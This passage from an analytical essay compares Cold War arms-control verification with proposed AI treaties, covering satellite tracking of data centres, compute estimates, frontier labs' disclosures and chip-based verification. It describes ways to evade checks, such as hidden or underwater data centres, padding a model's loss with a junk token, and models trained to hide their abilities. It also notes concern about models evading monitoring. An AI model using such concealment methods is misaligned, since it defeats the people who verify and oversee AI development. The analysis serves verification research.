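Iraq before 2003 had little left to hide about its weapons but still obstructed inspectors. A common explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted to deter an attack by Iran by leaving it unsure whether he had chemical or biological weapons. But almost all the visits that Iraq blocked involved his palaces or the security office that protected him, which suggests that the aim was to keep him safe. A bluff aimed at Iran could have used any suspicious site. Under either explanation, the Iraqi government valued a secret that satellites could not photograph, and kept it despite American worst-case estimates.

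Russia, which has parity and faces much better satellites than Gorbachev did, suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

Satellite visibility was therefore not enough to make a state open up. Whether it was necessary in the Soviet case is less clear. Parity and Gorbachev's belief that an attack was unlikely might have made inspections at missile bases acceptable without it, and the August 1986 debate centered on things that satellites had never shown. Satellites were more likely a real help than a necessity. They left fewer secrets at the bases for inspectors to find, and they could detect the testing and training that a hidden missile force would need. That made it easier for Washington to settle for inspections at listed sites, which were less risky for Moscow than a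 search of the whole country.

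## How much of AI development can be seen from outside

If premise 1 holds for AI, outsiders can already see most of what a government or company might want to keep secret about its development. The premise is most likely to hold for compute, because developers train and run the largest models in buildings that use as much electricity as a city.

### What gives a data centre away

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centres with commercial satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory:

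- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel units in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open grey slab with electrical equipment on it. In China a building often covers it, but the cables still come out.

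A building the size of a data centre with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study also found that satellite images are more useful for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an outsider with free satellite images could see that the building was behind its announced schedule.

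Large data centres also appear in public records. American companies need air-quality permits for diesel generators, and the applications often give their number and power. In Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility published the locations of two substations for Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and later announced that the site would receive 300 megawatts. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, when the company had been offered permits for only 15.

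Chip shipments are another source of information, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Knowing who owns the chips limits how many could be at unknown sites, although it does not reveal where each chip is.

### The public survey of AI sites

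Epoch AI's survey began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now covers 96 sites in several countries. The computing equipment at these sites can draw 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent chance that the true share lies between 30 and 79 per cent. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and many sites below 100 megawatts are too obscure to appear in its sources, so the rest of the compute is not necessarily hidden.

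Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or existing databases before it buys a photograph, which matters for premise 1. It found Amazon's data centres in Mississippi after the *New York Times* reported on them. Its analysts then searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could always pick out even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look. So Epoch AI's survey mainly shows what outsiders can learn when owners are not trying to hide their data centres. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, spies and intercepted communications, and can presumably find more.

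Epoch AI estimates how much power a site uses by identifying the type of cooling equipment, counting the units and measuring their fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. The estimates are usually less accurate than this. Epoch AI calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates of power for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though it adjusted its model using some of the same cases it used to check the model. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that estimates of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two.

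Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### From power to training compute

An analyst who knows a site's power can estimate how much computation a training run there would involve:

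training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × chip speed × utilisation × time

One example is the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts. If that estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, the equipment can draw between 589 and 1,154 megawatts.

The next step is to work out how many chips this power supports and how fast they are. Epoch AI combines the two into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Each uses about 0.81 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and the network.

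Some chips need more power than others for the same work. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw 1,037 megawatts, a quarter more than Abilene, but has a fifth less compute because Amazon uses its own chips. The site needs 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Photographs of a building's roof don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time, so an analyst without purchase records would have to allow for both types.

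Utilisation is how fast the chips run in practice, as a share of their rated speed. They lose time waiting for data, waiting for one another and breaking down. Suppose utilisation is 40 per cent, but could be anything from 30 to 50. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, but this does not settle the utilisation figure, because a chip that is waiting still uses power. Finally, suppose the run lasts 90 days, but outsiders can only say it took between 60 and 120.

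| Running result | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power, megawatts | 589 | 824 | 1,154 | 2.0 |
| H100-equivalents | 464,000 | 1,019,000 | 1,427,000 | 3.1 |
| Useful operations per second | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 5.1 |
| Operations in the whole run | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 10 |

The tenfold range in the last row assumes that every error is in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the answer is more likely to be within a factor of about two of the middle of the range, which would be accurate enough for many purposes.

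But the calculation also assumes that one training run used the whole site. If it used only a quarter, the low figure falls to 3.6 × 10²⁶. If the site was only used to answer users' questions in those months, the correct figure is zero.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the central figures, Abilene could pass the highest limit in about two weeks and the lowest in 21 minutes. A better estimate of the site's power would not help anyone check whether it had passed a limit.

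### What a photograph of the roof leaves out

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to work out from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. Epoch AI's results partly answer the objection about power, but the number and type of chips remain hard to determine, and photographs reveal even less about what the chips are doing.

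An analyst may not be able to tell whether a site does AI work at all. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. This is probably too pessimistic for the largest new sites, where AI chips need unusually dense cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, only two of the three zones at Huawei's complex in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have the cooling capacity typical of AI. But cooling is only indirect evidence, and other industries can look similar. For example, the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts.

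Photographs can show that a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured streaks that appear over cooling fans when the blades are moving, and it also noticed parked cars. These signs don't show whose work is running. Epoch AI often does not know who uses an American data centre, or how much of it they use, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from Oracle, Amazon and others on secret terms.

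Photographs cannot show whether a site is training a model or serving users, since the same chips can do both. Measuring the site's power use might help, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could disguise it.

A missile silo was much easier to interpret, because its size often revealed the type of missile inside. Fitting a very different missile usually meant rebuilding the silo, which satellites could see. A silo also had only one use, so a limit on launchers was in effect a limit on missiles ready to fire.

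The operator of a data centre can switch its chips from serving users to training a new model within hours, without any change visible from outside. A treaty could limit the size of data centres and rely on satellites to check the largest, much as SALT did with silos. Satellites could not check a limit on training, just as they could not show American analysts what was inside the sheds that held the spare SS-20s.

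Construction gives some warning, because the largest sites take one to two years to go from empty land to operation. But estimates of the largest site soon go out of date. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Small sites and hidden ones

A government that wanted to break an agreement could build smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs disappear.

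| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts. Their evidence is one test, in which Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The test used known data centres, so it does not show how many factories the program would mistake for data centres in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the test does not rule out detecting smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies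 may do better.

The 10-megawatt figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone were, they write, outsiders could not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. They base their rough upper bound on chip records. They expect investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

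Infrared satellites can help find concealed data centres because chips give off heat even when the building is hidden. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for this purpose, but they also named ways around it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of both ordinary and infrared satellite imaging as "high" and thought governments could use either within a year. They were judging whether the methods are ready to use, so some hidden sites could still go undetected.

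Water hides heat well. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster on the seabed that releases 200 megawatts. Suppose that it is 100 metres wide and that its heat mixes through the top 10 metres of water. A current of only 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming to 0.3 degrees Celsius, which is within the natural variation of the sea surface. The calculation is:

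200,000,000 watts ÷ (4,000,000 joules per cubic metre per degree × 0.3 degrees × 100 metres × 10 metres) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

Underwater data centers still seem an unlikely way to cheat. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, and engineers cannot easily replace a faulty cable on the seabed. Observers could also watch for construction, since perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables such a site would need.

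Teague and colleagues consider it easier to hide a data centre in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not distinguish a data centre from an ordinary tunnel. A data centre disguised as a factory would be easier still to build, because chips can arrive in normal deliveries and staff can come and go without attracting attention.

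A government could also divide the work among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and needing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Exchanging data over long distances would slow training, but if this added 30 per cent to the cost, a state could easily afford it. Developers have already trained large models across more than one data centre. Nobody has shown publicly that a state could secretly do so across 20, although Scher and Thiergart expect it to become practical. They therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than search for data centres.

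Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also give satellites a minor part. They separate the search for hidden data centres from checking what known ones do. For the search, they rely on methods including whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

### How far compute is visible

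How visible compute is from outside depends on how much of it an activity needs. On the same assumptions as the Abilene example, a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days takes about 162,000 H100-equivalents. With chips like Abilene's, a single site for that run would need about 130 megawatts and be hard to hide, but 33 clusters of 5,000 H100-equivalents could do the same work. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period takes only about 160, which would fit in two shipping containers. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less compute to train a model of a given ability, so more of the work that worries governments will fit into places that satellites cannot identify.

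AI development is most visible to outsiders in the United States, which has more large AI data centres than any other country. Owners there publicise their sites, and utilities and local governments publish documents about them, so researchers can check one source against another. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts.

China's largest sites are visible too, but outsiders know less about what is in them. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger can draw 170 megawatts for computing and has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the compute at the largest American site. To get that figure, it assumed that Huawei uses its own chips, which need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and relied on a Chinese report that about 76 per cent of the rack space in the area was occupied. An analyst who assumed that the same power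 supplied chips like Abilene's would get 210,000, and gaps of this kind produced worst-case estimates in the Cold War.

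## Whether openness about AI models and methods would be cheap

In 1987 the Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20 missiles without giving any of them away. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives the model to everyone who downloads them. If it publishes its methods, meaning the algorithms, data preparation and training recipes that turn compute into a capable model, it gives nearly as much to a rival with enough chips. The Soviet equivalent would have been publishing the missile's blueprints, which the INF Treaty did not require.

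Openness about AI can therefore mean at least four things, with very different costs.

| What the developer discloses | What a rival gains | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Proof that the result is possible | Everything else |
| How capable it is | The developer's position and rate of progress | Methods and compute |
| How it was made | A recipe | Compute, data and skilled staff |
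| The weights | The model | Enough chips to run it |

Even announcing a model can help rivals, because they learn that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its weights and a description of its training. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so it is unclear how much the announcement helped.

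Publishing a model's weights also makes them available to both governments and criminals, and the developer cannot recall them. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the Soviet Union admitted inspectors only from the United States and could have expelled them.

### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

Developers would lose little by disclosing a model's capability if outsiders could already infer it from the size of the data centre. Recent figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that such inferences would often be wrong.

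Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good answers. Developers measure progress in pretraining by the loss:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives that token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

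On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and fitted two straight lines to the points. By their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

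More compute alone would not normally produce such a change. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, doubling the compute reduces the loss by only 3 per cent, and halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. The supply of chips did not suddenly speed up either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which was slower than in 2023. An analyst watching chip sales and construction sites would have had no reason to expect a break in February 2026.

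Better methods are the obvious explanation, but there is another. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and use compute it already had. If so, compute mattered a great deal, but its effect came late, so data centres would still have misled anyone trying to infer capability from them.

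The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between models. Broader measures do not show the break. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many capability tests had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which might explain the mismatch between the measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

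Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports a comparison of several OpenAI models by Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, using Anthropic's internal capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, yet OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

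Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier for the Stargate site at Abilene, that site could do 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half. Spread over 90 days, the same run would need about 16,000 H100-equivalents and 13 megawatts, barely above the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

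McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If he is right, an agreement that monitors only very large clusters could miss important models. backslashN (2026) raised this worry the next day in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Developers also need compute for experiments before a final training run, and Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research. A country with very few chips is therefore unlikely to lead, but counting chips is not enough to tell which of two well-equipped developers is ahead.

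### Whether secrecy inflates estimates of AI rivals

If premise 2 is right, outsiders will assume the worst because they cannot see capability directly. The DeepSeek case shows that the worst can be hard to identify.

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that comes to $5.6 million, excluding the cost of earlier research. DeepSeek did not publish how many chips it had in total. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which US export rules barred from China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought many were weaker types that Nvidia had been allowed to sell there.

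Outsiders could at least test whether the claim about the final run was plausible. DeepSeek had released the weights, so anyone could confirm that the model uses about 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing this by the reported chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or a sixth of its rated 8-bit speed, which is reasonable. The calculation assumes the token count is correct and doesn't show how many other chips DeepSeek owned.

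Some American planners feared that DeepSeek had many chips, which would mean export controls were leaking. Investors were more alarmed by a low number, because it implied that DeepSeek had found much cheaper methods. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. Unlike with missiles, where a higher count had always been worse news, a lower chip count is more worrying if the rival gets the same result.

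Anthropic's disclosure about compute can be read in the same two ways. Outsiders had overestimated how much it used, and not for the first time. Simon Willison quotes a correction by the AI writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. When the CIA revised its figures for Soviet spending in 1976, it learned that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought. Anthropic's rivals, by contrast, have learned that they underestimated how efficient its training is, which is unlikely to reassure them.

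Outsiders have also underestimated AI developers. From late 2024 many believed that pretraining had stopped producing better models, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats OpenAI's figures as evidence against this view. Mowshowitz points out that the same figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, so the sceptics described OpenAI's recent past fairly well, but they missed what came next. American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the mid-1960s failed in a similar way.

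Unreleased models also lead to underestimates, because outsiders can test only what a company sells. Anthropic's charts of December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

These cases are too few to show which error is more common, but they weaken premise 3 because most of the corrections would give a rival reason to hurry. Even a reassuring correction might not slow a competitor much, since AI companies buy chips to serve paying customers as well as to keep up with one another.

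### What OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose

As firms rather than states, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors, who prefer a company that looks strong. They also cannot offer each other treaties enforced by governments. Their conduct in late 2026 is still the best recent test of whether frontier developers find openness advantageous.

Pachocki admitted that publishing the loss figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind". McCandlish likewise thought that publishing the training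 figures would help competitors, but that the figures had become too important to keep secret.

This looks a little like the disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, in which one party's openness makes it awkward for another to stay silent. Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures four days before Anthropic did so. But outsiders can't easily check the figures, and both companies' figures were flattering because they showed rapid progress. The disclosures are better evidence that openness can be reciprocal than that a company loses little by it. Neither company argued that secrecy had been leading its rivals to assume the worst.

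Anthropic had been more guarded a month earlier, when METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted information could "accelerate other AI developers". Nathan Calvin, a policy specialist quoted by Mowshowitz, had no inside information but suspected that the redactions included pretraining figures. If so, OpenAI's example changed Anthropic's view of what it could safely publish.

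Kaplan also objected to loss as a basis for limits. According to 凤凰网科技, he argued that a developer could easily make its model's loss worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and −ln(0) is infinite.

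An auditor would notice that, but a developer could more subtly train a model to put 10 per cent of its probability on a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. The probability of every real token would then fall by a tenth, which would add −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the loss. At the pace OpenAI has kept since February 2026, this would conceal eight months of progress. To use the model normally, the developer would only have to set its software never to choose that token.

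Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch most such tricks by reading the training algorithms and data, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. But an auditor who did this only to confirm the model's capabilities would also learn how the developer made it. Coe and Vaynman's problem of colocated secrets, where inspecting one thing exposes others kept with it, is therefore larger here than it was at a missile base.

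Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he said there was evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. He wanted developers to track several other things, including the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

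On 5 December 2026 the two companies disclosed findings they considered much more dangerous. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

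Announcing that the weaknesses existed was enough to encourage organisations to switch to newer encryption standards, which the findings do not affect. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers before the switch was complete. Even from the announcement, other researchers could learn that there were weaknesses to find and that they were not in the newer standards.

Withholding the details also did harm. On 2 December the National Security Agency had called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement by the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The companies' statement did not settle whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin was affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and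 OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) records that Bitcoin's price rose by about 3 per cent and fell back by mid-afternoon. This illustrates premise 2, since people who could not learn which systems were safe had reason to fear for all of them. The companies withheld the details anyway because they judged that fear to be the lesser harm.

### Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

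When competitors disclose their capabilities, they learn how close they are to one another. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the consequences in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by choosing less safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

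How much teams dislike losing depends on their enmity, e. With e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. With e = 0.5, it thinks the rival's success is half as good as its own. For two teams, the winner's safety in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1, is:

- μ/(2e) if no team knows any team's capability, including its own
- c/(1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability
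- Δ/e if both capabilities are public, where Δ is the leader's advantage

In the last formula, the leader chooses no more safety than Δ/e because, if it did, the other team would prefer to overtake it by cutting its own safety. The leader can therefore be more careful when it is further ahead.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster if nobody knows | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if both are public |
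|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information generally makes the race more dangerous. But a developer deciding whether to publish already knows its own capability, so the last two columns matter most for its decision. Publishing reduces the danger when neglecting safety can easily decide the race and the teams do not hate losing too much (second row). It increases the danger when capability matters more (third row), because two strong teams that would have been careful may discover that they are nearly level. In the first row, publishing makes no difference.

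*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, extends the model by letting the weaker performer win sometimes. It calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and finds that public information is usually safer than private information unless the race is decisive enough. Rivals that learn they are far apart may compete less hard, but those that learn they are close may cut back on safety.

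A government therefore has some reason to fear openness about capability if it expects the first very powerful AI to settle the contest, and less reason if it expects many rounds of competition. But neither model covers the harm from revealing methods, which would also help the weaker side catch up. Under the formula Δ/e, a smaller lead means less safety, so publishing methods could make the race more dangerous even if nobody minded losing the secrets.

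### How to check compliance without learning the secrets

The INF scanner at Votkinsk could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. AI agreements would need something similar. Baker (2023) reviewed the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures and that states had accepted inspectors close to sensitive material. Baker thought AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided engineers first developed secure ways to inspect chips without exposing users' data and software.

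Yonadav Shavit described one such method the same year in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* It works roughly as follows:

1. While a chip trains a model, it occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data and its intermediate weights.
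3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that each fingerprint matches a permitted run. A computer that both sides trust repeats small parts of the run and reports only whether they match.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a banned run used one chip in a hundred, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing it. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so the method still depends on tracking chips from the factory.

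Methods for checking large-scale AI work confidentially are not ready for a treaty. In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches, using security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. They expected that states could eventually combine these approaches to do the checking, but many of the devices did not yet exist or had not faced determined attackers, including governments with physical possession of the chips.

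A more basic problem is that chip checks are best at confirming how much compute a developer used. The Claude figures suggest that a government could stay within a limit of 10²⁶ operations and still produce models near the frontier. A limit on capability would be more useful but harder to check. Inspectors could test a model inside the developer's building without copying its weights, but they would also have to confirm that it was the developer's best model and that nobody had trained it to hide its abilities.

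Companies already allow limited access of this kind. METR saw confidential evidence at Anthropic, published its conclusions and disclosed what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company to track how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic can accept this because it trusts the evaluators not to pass its methods to competitors. It would have far less reason to trust inspectors from the Chinese government. Even with this access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, a problem that visitors to Soviet laboratories also had.

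### Whether theft and open weights do the work of satellites

Inspection of Soviet bases became safer once American satellites had revealed the bases' secrets. AI secrets leak too. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. A model's weights would be a more valuable target, and they are easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would transfer in about three hours at 100 megabytes a second.

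A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation gives the developer some of the original model's abilities but not its weights, and it works only on models the developer can query.

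A stolen model adds to the thief's capability, whereas a satellite photograph of a missile silo gave the United States no new weapon. Both superpowers also knew roughly what the satellites could see, and after 1972 they promised not to interfere with them. A developer rarely knows what spies have taken, and if it finds out, it is more likely to tighten security than to invite inspectors. Proposed limits on training could make theft more tempting. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better methods that they were not allowed to use, and that thieves could pass these methods to developers outside the agreement.

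Open-weight models are a closer equivalent to satellites because their developers publish the weights for anyone to examine. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months before. Open weights therefore show fairly well what was possible half a year ago, but not what a company such as Anthropic has built since or how.

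A company that leads by six or seven months could give away most of its lead by publishing this month's methods. It loses little by publishing methods that competitors have already matched and described, much as the Soviet Union lost little by showing visitors an SS-11 command post when it was already retiring the missile.
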